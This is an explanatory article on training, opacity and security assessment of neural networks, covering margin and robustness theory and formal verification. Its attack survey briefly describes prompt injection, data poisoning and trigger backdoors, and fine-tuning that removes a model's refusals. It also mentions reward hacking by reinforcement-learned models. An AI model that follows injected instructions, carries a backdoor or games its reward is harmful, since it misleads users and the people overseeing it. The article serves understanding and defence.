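# How Predictable and How Secure Are Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent?

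## How neural networks are built and trained, and how they differ from written software

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Programmers choose the general form of the function, but a training procedure sets the parameters, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks sort images, filter spam and help steer vehicles. Large language models, which are also neural networks, write text and code and operate other software.

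Assessing a system's security means establishing what it will do in ordinary use and under attack, and with what confidence. The practice developed around programs that people wrote and other people could read. Nobody has written down a neural network's behaviour, so to predict its response to an untried input, an assessor has to reason from how training works, from tests, or from whatever researchers can recover from the network's parameters. Meanwhile, an attacker may be looking for an input or a piece of training data that makes the output wrong.

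### Layers of weighted sums

The basic unit of a network takes several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products (usually with a constant, which is also a parameter) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and no constant, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight is −1 instead, the unit outputs 0.5. A layer is a set of these units that all take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

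Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With ReLU, each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a single weighted sum, but when one unit flips, that formula changes. A large network has far more of these on-off patterns than anyone could list, so knowing its formula for one input is little help in predicting its output for an input some distance away.

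Current language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then applies an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value for every position by weighted sums, scores each query against the keys, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values, using those proportions as weights. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where softmax is the conversion into proportions and d is the length of a key. The feed-forward step puts each position separately through a small network of the kind described above. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks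 one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### One step of gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one parameter w and one input x, and its prediction is w·x. In this example, the training data contain a single example, with x = 2 and a correct answer, or target, of 1, and w starts at 0.2. In a real run, the starting values are random, and a number called the seed fixes them along with other random choices, such as the order of the data. With w at 0.2, the prediction is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Here it is the squared error, 0.6² = 0.36.

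The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. For the squared error it equals 2 × (prediction − target) × x, or 2 × (−0.6) × 2 = −2.4. The minus sign means that a slightly larger w would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.44. The prediction is now 0.88 and the loss is 0.0144, a twenty-fifth of what it was. A second step brings w to 0.488, and further steps bring it closer to 0.5, where the loss is zero. Too large a step size can increase the loss. A step size of 0.3 would have sent w to 0.92 and nearly doubled the loss, and every later step would have increased it further.

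With one example and one parameter, only one value of the parameter fits. If the example has a second input, also equal to 2, with its own weight, any pair of weights that sum to 0.5 fits perfectly. Large networks can fit their training data in an enormous number of ways. A training method tends to settle on one kind of fit, and this tendency, called its implicit bias, affects what the network does on inputs outside the training data.

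Backpropagation computes the slope for every parameter in one forward pass and one backward pass, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, starting at the output. In a network with billions of parameters, nudging them one at a time and re-running the network would take billions of runs for every step. Suppose a first parameter of 0.5 multiplies the input 2, and ReLU passes on the result, 1. A second parameter of 0.4 then multiplies that, so the prediction is again 0.4 against a target of 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. Multiplying this by the second parameter's input, 1, gives that parameter's slope, −1.2. The first parameter's slope is −1.2 times the second parameter, 0.4, times the original input, 2, which is −0.96. If ReLU had output zero, both slopes would have been zero and neither parameter would have changed.

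Gradient descent adjusts each parameter by an exact calculation that doesn't specify what the parameter is for. The calculation moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples, given the current values of all the others.

### How developers train a current language model

Most leading developers disclose little about their training runs. An exception is the K2-Horizon family of models, which the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026 with training data, code and intermediate versions. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the institute's whole training process. It is not publicly known how far undisclosed training methods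 differ from it.

The largest model in the family has 61 layers and 379 billion parameters, which take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. From the fourth layer on, each layer has 192 alternative feed-forward blocks, or "experts", and a small routing function selects eight of them for each token, in addition to one that is always used. As a result, only about 23.6 billion parameters are active for each token.

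Training begins with collecting web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the model family's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that software pipelines produced them. Nobody has read all of this material. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 80,000 years to get through the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest model.

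| Stage of the largest K2-Horizon model | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first phase | Web-heavy mix of text and code | 7.05 trillion tokens, 210,000 steps |
| Pretraining, second phase | The same kinds of text in an updated mix | 8.05 trillion tokens, 240,000 steps |
| Mid-training | Long documents, reasoning, code, records of tool use | 1.9 trillion tokens, 57,000 steps |
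| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in five domains, with automatic scoring | 4.7 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations of good answers | About 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large dataset. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 1.39 when that probability is a quarter and 0.69 when it is a half. The K2 Team trained for 450,000 steps, averaging the loss over about 33.6 million tokens at each step before updating the parameters. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales each parameter's step by a running record of its recent gradients and pulls weights slightly towards zero. The peak step size was 0.00014.

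The team chose such settings largely by experimenting on small models. It first planned to use twice as many tokens per step, then tried halving the number on three small networks. The final training loss fell by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text held back from training, one network improved by 1.1 per cent and another by 0.4 per cent, while the third got slightly worse. The team then halved the number of tokens per step for the 379-billion-parameter run. This was little evidence for such an expensive decision, but that is normal, because nobody can afford to try the alternatives at full size. The loss also sometimes jumps during a run, so the team saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps and could resume from an earlier one.

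Fine-tuning is the shorter later training that shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations with the same kind of loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a search or a piece of work in a simulated office, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain from answering). It then merged their parameters into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The order varies between developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another fully open model family, from the Allen Institute for AI, which is trained first on demonstrations, then on pairs of better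 and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including about 47 days for pretraining and mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that theory gives less guidance for the later stages, so they had to run each one several times with different settings to find out which worked.

These later stages use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for two open models. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, while SmolLM3 used 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. Post-training accounts for under one per cent of the tokens in both cases, and for the largest K2-Horizon model the supervised stage accounts for about two per cent. This data still contributes a great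 deal to the habits that a user notices, such as answering a question instead of continuing it.

### What an assessor of written software has, and what is missing here

An assessor of an ordinary program can ask for a specification, read the code, trace a wrong output to the lines that produced it, and judge a patch by which parts of the program it affects. Many programs have incomplete specifications and code that no current employee understands, but a team with enough time and money can fix these problems because each behaviour comes from an instruction that somebody wrote.

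A trained network has no specification in this sense. The pretraining loss defines success on the training text, but it doesn't specify what the model should do with, say, a request for a stranger's medical records. Reinforcement learning comes closer, since a verifier checks whether the model completed a task correctly. But it checks only the tasks in the training set, and an output can score highly without doing what the developer wanted. Engineers call this reward hacking, and the evaluation in *K2-Horizon* includes an audit for it.

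Anyone can read the code that defines K2-Horizon's layers and runs its training, and can confirm that it uses the attention formula stated above. But how the model responds to a particular request depends on the 758 gigabytes of numbers, which no one wrote and which have no comments explaining them.

Tracing a fault runs into the same obstacle. A debugger can display every multiplication that produced a wrong token, but these calculations involve billions of parameters and don't explain the error. An open release helps somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues point out that theirs lets users trace the model's reasoning text back to the original training data. A matching document shows where an answer may have come from, but showing that the answer would have been different without that document would require training the model again.

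Developers also cannot patch a neural network locally, as they would a program. The two mid-sized small models in the K2-Horizon family tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training on extended tasks. A programmer would fix such a fault by changing a condition in one function. The K2 Team instead collected looping outputs from the models, paired them with preferred alternatives and briefly trained the models further on these pairs. Such training can change any of a model's parameters, so developers can only find out whether it has disturbed unrelated behaviour by testing for it.

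All four aids are still available for the code around the network. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, defines an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. The rest of the system consists of logins, databases, logs and the software that carries out the model's requests, and an assessor can treat these as usual. For example, engineers can specify, read, test and patch a rule that no payment leaves without a human signature, and if they have built it properly, it holds whatever the network outputs. The rule limits the damage from a bad output but doesn't make bad outputs rarer. If the safeguard is itself a network, such as a trained filter for harmful requests, it lacks the same aids as the network it protects.

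*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related comparison with cryptography (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, whereas widely used learning algorithms have no such information-theoretic proofs, and many defences are used because they appear to work. The contrast is a little overstated, since most everyday encryption relies on the assumption that certain computations are difficult. It is still a fair description of an assessor's position, because a defence that has stopped every known attack may fail against the next one.

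### Opacity, data sensitivity and brittle generalisation

A neural network is opaque when there is no readable account of how its parameters produce its behaviour. Opacity is different from secrecy. K2-Horizon remains opaque even though its developers have published nearly everything there is to publish about it.

Data sensitivity is the degree to which a small change in training data changes the trained network's behaviour. A network needs some sensitivity to learn, but assessors worry when a handful of examples among trillions of tokens has a disproportionately large effect, or affects behaviour on a subject the examples never mention. Interactions between training stages make these effects harder to anticipate. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which a model's mid-training data accidentally included test questions, and reinforcement learning then worked as well with meaningless rewards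 as with correct ones. Anyone who examined only the reinforcement learning stage would have misjudged what improved the scores.

A network's generalisation is brittle when it performs well on data like its training data but fails on inputs that differ in ways a person would think minor. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, the remaining gaps included unfamiliar formats for the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. A human worker would hardly notice if the same job came on a different form. Distribution shift is a related term for a difference between the data a network was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, for instance because the new data come from a later year or another camera. Brittle networks fail under shifts that other networks handle well.

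Opacity makes the other two problems worse. If assessors had a readable account of the network, they could work out which inputs the network would fail on and which training examples had mattered, instead of having to find out by experiment.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's aim. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that this puts one technique under several headings, and sort attacks by mechanism instead. Sorting by mechanism suits an assessor better, because the mechanism shows what needs guarding. Apart from attacks that steal the model or its training data, most mechanisms act on one of three things.

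Input attacks change what goes into a network without changing the network itself. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. The NIST taxonomy mentions altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. When an application combines its own instructions with outside text in a single input, an attacker who controls the outside text can insert instructions that the model follows.

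Attackers can also act before a network is deployed, by inserting harmful examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues include the internet text used to train large models in the data that attackers can manipulate. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an image classifier might work normally until a picture contains a small square of white pixels, and then output whatever label the attacker picked. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor, since the attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that ordinary data do not contain.

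Some attacks change a model's stored parameters directly. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can ship a tampered model. A user with access to fine-tuning can train away a model's refusals. In a Rowhammer attack, a program on the same machine electrically disturbs memory cells until stored bits flip. Ordinary security tools help somewhat. A cryptographic checksum will show whether a file has changed since the supplier published it, but not whether the supplier's version was clean, and it will not detect a bit that flips in memory after loading.

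How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at outputs. A gray-box attacker is anyone in between, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model and so has its parameters but not its training data. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains that anyone may copy and run such a model's parameters and alter them by fine-tuning. K2-Horizon and Olmo 3 go further and give everyone, attackers and assessors alike, nearly white-box access. With a closed model, an outside assessor usually has only black-box access unless the developer grants more. If the assessor searches for failures under those conditions and finds none, that is weak evidence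 about what an attacker with a stolen copy of the parameters could find.

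## Theory of training: which solution gradient descent finds

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and two fits with the same training loss can give different outputs on almost any other input. A low loss is therefore little evidence of which function the network has learned. Theorists have tried to work out which fit the training method produces.

In the earlier two-input example, any two weights that sum to 0.5 fit perfectly. Both inputs are equal, so every step of gradient descent changes the two weights by the same amount. Starting from 0 and 0, it ends at 0.25 and 0.25, while starting from 0.2 and 0, it ends at 0.35 and 0.15. Both times it ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it started. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cite proofs that this holds in general for linear models trained on squared error.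 Their own theorem partly describes which solution gradient descent finds for deep networks that sort inputs into classes.

### The margin theorem

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. For an input x it outputs a number Φ(θ; x), where θ stands for all the parameters, and the sign of that number is its decision. An example's margin is the output times the correct label y, so it is positive when the decision is right. The usual classification losses shrink as margins grow but never reach zero. The simplest is the exponential loss, which sums e^(−margin) over the training examples. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making the parameters larger.

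The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A stack of L ReLU layers has this property if it has no bias terms after the first layer. For example, doubling every parameter of such a network with three layers multiplies its outputs by eight but doesn't change its decisions. The decisions therefore depend only on the direction of θ, meaning the proportions among the parameters.

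Lyu and Li assume that at some moment the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their main analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. From that moment on, they prove, a smoothed version of the smallest margin, divided by the parameters' length to the power L, never decreases. Any direction that the parameters approach is the direction of a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

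minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Solving the problem means finding the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case margin at a fixed parameter size. Lyu and Li also constructed a homogeneous function on which the parameters circle forever without approaching any one direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) then proved that this cannot happen for a technical class of functions that includes ReLU networks.

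Training favours large margins because an example's loss falls exponentially as its margin grows. An example with margin 5 contributes e⁵, or about 148, times as much to the loss as an example with margin 10. As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for most of every update.

Being a KKT point is a weaker condition than being a solution. At a KKT point, θ satisfies all the constraints and equals a weighted sum of the margins' gradients at the training examples. No weight is negative, and any example whose margin exceeds 1 has weight zero. To a first approximation, no tiny change to the parameters can then reduce their norm without breaking a constraint. This guarantees the best solution for a linear classifier but not for a network. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives very simple settings in which gradient flow fails to maximise the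 margin even locally.

A bigger problem for a security assessor is that this normalised margin compares outputs with the size of the parameters. An assessor wants the robustness margin, the smallest change to an input that changes the network's decision. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the two margins are equal. For a network, Lyu and Li point out that dividing the normalised margin by a bound on how steeply the output can change gives only a lower bound on the robustness margin. They hoped that longer training would raise this lower bound, and robustness did improve noticeably in their experiments, but the gains were slow. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the normalised margin of an image network had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. A schedule that enlarged the steps as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, but also drove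 the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard floating-point arithmetic to represent.

### Training can miss a robust network that exists

Gradient descent can find a network that is far less robust than the best possible one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, of any width. Each input is a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and the training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, as random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be. The number of training examples is limited, to about a third of d if the inputs are exactly orthogonal.

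Suppose d is 10,000, so that every input has length 100, and there are 1,000 orthogonal examples, half in each class. A robust network for these data is easy to write down: each example gets its own hidden unit, whose weights point towards that example and whose constant keeps the unit switched off for all the others. With this construction, from Vardi and colleagues, changing a training input by less than 25 cannot flip its class.

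A plain linear rule, by comparison, gets its weights by multiplying each of the 1,000 examples by its label, adding the results and dividing by 10,000. It also classifies every example correctly, with outputs of exactly +1 and −1. But an attacker can move one of these inputs to the decision boundary by shifting it by 0.1 along all 1,000 directions at once. Each shift changes the output by only 0.001, and together they change it by 1. The combined shift has length √(1,000 × 0.1²), or about 3.2.

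Vardi and colleagues prove that nonlinear ReLU networks also have this weakness at every KKT point. A single perturbation flips the classification of every training example when it is added to examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other. Its size is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), where m is the number of examples and c is the smaller class's share of them. If m grows in proportion to d and the examples stay almost orthogonal, the perturbation stays bounded, while the robust network tolerates changes that grow like √d. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so the figures of 25 and 3.2 illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the behavior of any real network.

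The perturbation's direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Someone who knew the training data could compute this direction without access to the network, and the same direction would work on any network of this type that training might reach, whatever its width or starting parameters. Vardi and colleagues also tested the perturbation on training sets much larger than the input dimension, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it still changed the labels the network assigned to almost all the examples.

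In practice, the proof is limited because it covers only inputs that the network was trained on and needs fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits by assuming that the data come in k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each example is a centre plus random noise. The network again has one hidden layer of any width. With somewhat more training examples than clusters (k·ln²d is enough), every KKT point classifies fresh examples correctly with high probability. But at these same KKT points, a single perturbation of size at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, changes the predicted class of nearly all fresh examples. Yet there is a network that is just as accurate and tolerates any perturbation of size up to √d/8.

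In this setting, the same property of training produces both a high test score and a severe weakness. An assessor with a held-out test set would see excellent results and no sign of the weakness. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is equally accurate and far harder to fool, as Frei and colleagues note. The result holds at every width, so a lack of capacity can't explain the weakness.

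The theorem shows a weakness only when there are many clusters. With two or three, the guaranteed perturbation is about as long as the inputs, so it doesn't show that the network is vulnerable. The clusters are also much simpler than real data, and a single linear boundary separates the two classes with high probability. The proofs don't rule out other explanations of adversarial examples, which come from experiments on trained models. They do refute the general rule that ordinary training will find a robust network whenever one exists and the network is large enough, since even an artificial counterexample is enough to refute it.

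### Changing the activation function

The fragility depends on the network's design as well as on gradient descent. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept nearly the same clustered data and changed the hidden units. A ReLU unit's response is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Their polynomial version multiplies that response by the cosine raised to the power p − 1, so p = 1 gives ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a unit whose weights point 60 degrees away from the input responds at a quarter of the ReLU strength, while the response of a unit aligned with the input is unchanged.

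This changes what the units learn early in training. Starting from very small parameters, units first rotate and only later grow. Ordinary ReLU units rotate towards the average direction of a whole class, which gives a classifier much like the linear sum above. When p is 3 or more, each unit responds mainly to the cluster it already points towards and tends to settle there. For K clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal calculate that the classifier built from class averages fails at perturbations of about 1/√K (0.1 for 100 clusters), while the one built from individual clusters withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71 regardless of K.

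These radii are proven for two classifiers that Min and Vidal wrote down. In 2024, they conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, supported by experiments and a proof about the early phase of training on simplified data. In one experiment, networks with 2,000 hidden units trained on ten clusters ended up close to the predicted classifiers. The evidence on real data is weaker. Networks trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits became more robust and slightly more accurate as p increased, but, contrary to the theory, their units did not learn individual digits. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in a 2025 paper that gradient flow finds robust solutions with this activation on clustered data.

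So the two lines of work are compatible. A developer who knew that the data came in nearly orthogonal clusters could choose an activation function to suit them. For most data, nobody knows the structure well enough to prove that a particular activation function suits it.

### How long the good solution takes

The margin theorem describes the limit of endless training. Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how fast ordinary gradient descent approaches that limit, in a case where the limit is as robust as it could be. Their network has a single number x as input and two ReLU units:

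Φ(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The two training examples are x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1. The best decision boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both. Gradient flow converges to it once the loss, the average of the two exponential terms, has fallen below 0.5.

Gradient descent eventually leaves each unit active on only one of the examples. The first unit then responds only to x = +1, and each step adds the same amount, ½η·e^(−(w₁+b₁)), to both w₁ and b₁, where η is the step size. As the fit improves, the exponential shrinks and so does the step, with the result that the weights grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps. The second unit mirrors this on the other example. The boundary lies where the two units cancel, at

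x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant, which is half the initial value of w₁ + w₂ if b₁ and b₂ start at zero. The denominator keeps growing, roughly like ln t after t steps. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, unless the numerator settles at exactly zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that this holds for almost all starting parameters from which the loss is below 0.5.

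In this example, w₁ starts at 2.8 and w₂ at −0.4, with both constants at zero and a step size of 0.1. The update rules give the following values.

| Step | b₂ − b₁ | w₁ − w₂ | Boundary x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.01 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| 10³ | 1.13 | 6.3 | 0.18 |
| 10⁶ | 1.20 | 13.1 | 0.092 |
| 10¹² | 1.20 | 26.9 | 0.045 |

The boundary starts in the best position, but training moves it away because the two units start unequal and the weaker one has to grow more. The offset then halves each time the logarithm of the step count doubles, so it halves by step one million and again by step one trillion. For comparison, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps.

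Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with a standard random start. The network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them, and the numerator settled at 1 or above in more than a tenth of those. In a run with a numerator that large, the boundary would come within 0.01 of the best position only once the denominator reached about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

How much this slow convergence matters depends on what the assessor needs. In the worked case, the robustness margin is already 0.82 out of a possible 1 after a thousand steps, which many people would accept. But an assessor who wants to rely on a proof about the limit has a problem, because a real run stops long before the limit describes it. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow pair of units can arise inside them. This is plausible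 but unproven. Methods that enlarge the step as the loss falls are provably much faster for linear classifiers, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network the larger steps can overshoot and switch units off permanently.

### From these theorems to deployed models

The margin theorem holds at any depth, but the robustness results above cover only networks with a single hidden layer. A deployed language model also violates other assumptions. It is not homogeneous, because doubling the weights that produce its attention scores changes the proportions that softmax computes from those scores. It also cannot fit its pretraining data perfectly, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents, and no parameters can give every continuation a probability near one. A small image classifier trained for many passes over a fixed labelled set is much closer to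 what the theorems describe.

The solution also depends on the optimiser. The margin above, which measures parameter size by the sum of squares, applies to plain gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to a family of related methods, each with its own measure of parameter size. Language model developers mostly use Adam or its variants, such as AdamW, which was used in the K2-Horizon runs. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam tends towards KKT points of a problem in which size is the largest absolute value of any single parameter. The proof requires a step size that decays quickly and a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

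Developers often keep the step size constant or let it decay slowly, which changes the result. A follow-up paper, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), considers step sizes proportional to t^α. It proves that for deep linear networks, which have layers but no ReLU, no single norm describes where Adam ends up when α is greater than 1/L − 1/2. This range includes a constant step size for any network of more than two layers. Under these schedules, the gradients shrink so fast that Adam's running record of them, which scales the steps, keeps the proportions it acquired early in training, when the gradients still depended heavily on the starting parameters. Different starting parameters can therefore lead to different final directions on the same data, which may be one reason training runs with different seeds give different results.

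For homogeneous networks in general, Gronich and Vardi show that each such run still approaches a KKT point of some margin problem. But the run determines the weights in that problem, so nobody can write the problem down beforehand. They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images. As predicted, the margin based on the largest parameter was highest under the fastest-decaying schedule and lowest under the near-constant and constant ones. They leave non-homogeneous networks, the kind most developers use, to future work.

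The non-robustness proofs of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues use the sum-of-squares problem, so they don't automatically apply to Adam. But nobody has proved that Adam's solutions are more robust.

The same uncertainty affects privacy. At a KKT point, the parameters are a weighted sum of gradients at particular training examples, and researchers have used this relationship to reconstruct training data from networks trained with gradient descent. A recent paper argued that Adam makes such reconstruction difficult because it favours the largest-parameter margin. Gronich and Vardi show that Adam does not favour that margin in some common settings. They leave open whether an attacker could exploit the margin it favours instead.

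## Theory of checking: what can be proved about a finished network

After training, the parameters are fixed, and anyone who has them can calculate the network's output for any input. Formal verification uses the parameters to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified set. Such a proof, called a certificate, doesn't depend on how gradient descent found the parameters, so it needs none of the assumptions about data and step sizes that limit the theorems about training. It can also cover infinitely many inputs, while a test covers only one. The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require.

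### Bounds and splitting

For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs in f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) return their inputs unchanged, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, has to show that f never falls below 0.7 on this range.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces x with its whole range and computes the range of each unit in turn. The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0. This bound is correct but too weak, because it pairs the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 1, although both units always receive the same x.

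Splitting the range reduces the error. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so f ≥ 0.5. The upper half gives the same bound. Splitting the range into quarters gives f ≥ 0.75, which completes the proof. Pieces of width w give f ≥ 1 − w, so proving f ≥ 0.99 takes a hundred pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves f ≥ 1.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting every input's range into quarters makes 4 pieces for one input, 1,024 for five and about 10¹⁸ for thirty. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the number of pieces has 1,850 digits. A verifier can also split on units, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Only units that could be either on or off within the given input range need this, but each one can double the number of cases. Twenty such units give up to about a million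 cases, and a hundred give up to about 10³⁰.

Bound propagation reduces the splitting by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Both units are on for every x between 0 and 1, so the verifier can write them as x + 1 and x, subtract, and get exactly 1 without splitting.

On a wider range, the units can switch. For x between −2 and 1, the smallest value of f is 0, but intervals prove only f ≥ −1. Bound propagation encloses each unit between straight lines. On this range ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 2)/3, and ReLU(x + 1) never falls below the line a(x + 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Therefore

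f(x) ≥ a(x + 1) − (x + 2)/3

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. It equals −a at x = −2 and 2a − 1 at x = 1. The best choice, a = 1/3, gives f ≥ −1/3, which is closer but still not enough. Splitting the second unit into its off and on cases finishes the proof. If x is negative, that unit is off and f = ReLU(x + 1), which cannot be negative. Otherwise both units are on and f = 1.

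Branch and bound repeats these steps on a large network. The verifier computes bounds, drops every branch where they prove the property, and splits only the remaining branches. Tight bounds can eliminate many cases early, but if the bounds stay loose on most branches, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

### What current verifiers attempt

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the 2026 edition had 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN placed first among thirteen tools. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound and tunes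 its bounds by gradient ascent, much like the choice of slope above. Like most of the other tools, it ran on a cloud machine with a single graphics processor.

The time limits in this table are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total time and number of problems.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
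| ACAS Xu | Collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| ViT | Image classification by a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

Tools attempt these problems in the competition, but a problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can solve it. Parameter counts also overstate how much a proof covers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel vary, while others let all of them vary.

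The property usually checked is local robustness, which means that the predicted class of a particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Other benchmarks are closer to engineering requirements. One, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Some of its properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Another checks whether a network's predictions for a power grid could violate the grid's physical constraints by more than a set tolerance. Such proofs can be very useful to someone assessing a small network with a clearly defined numerical task.

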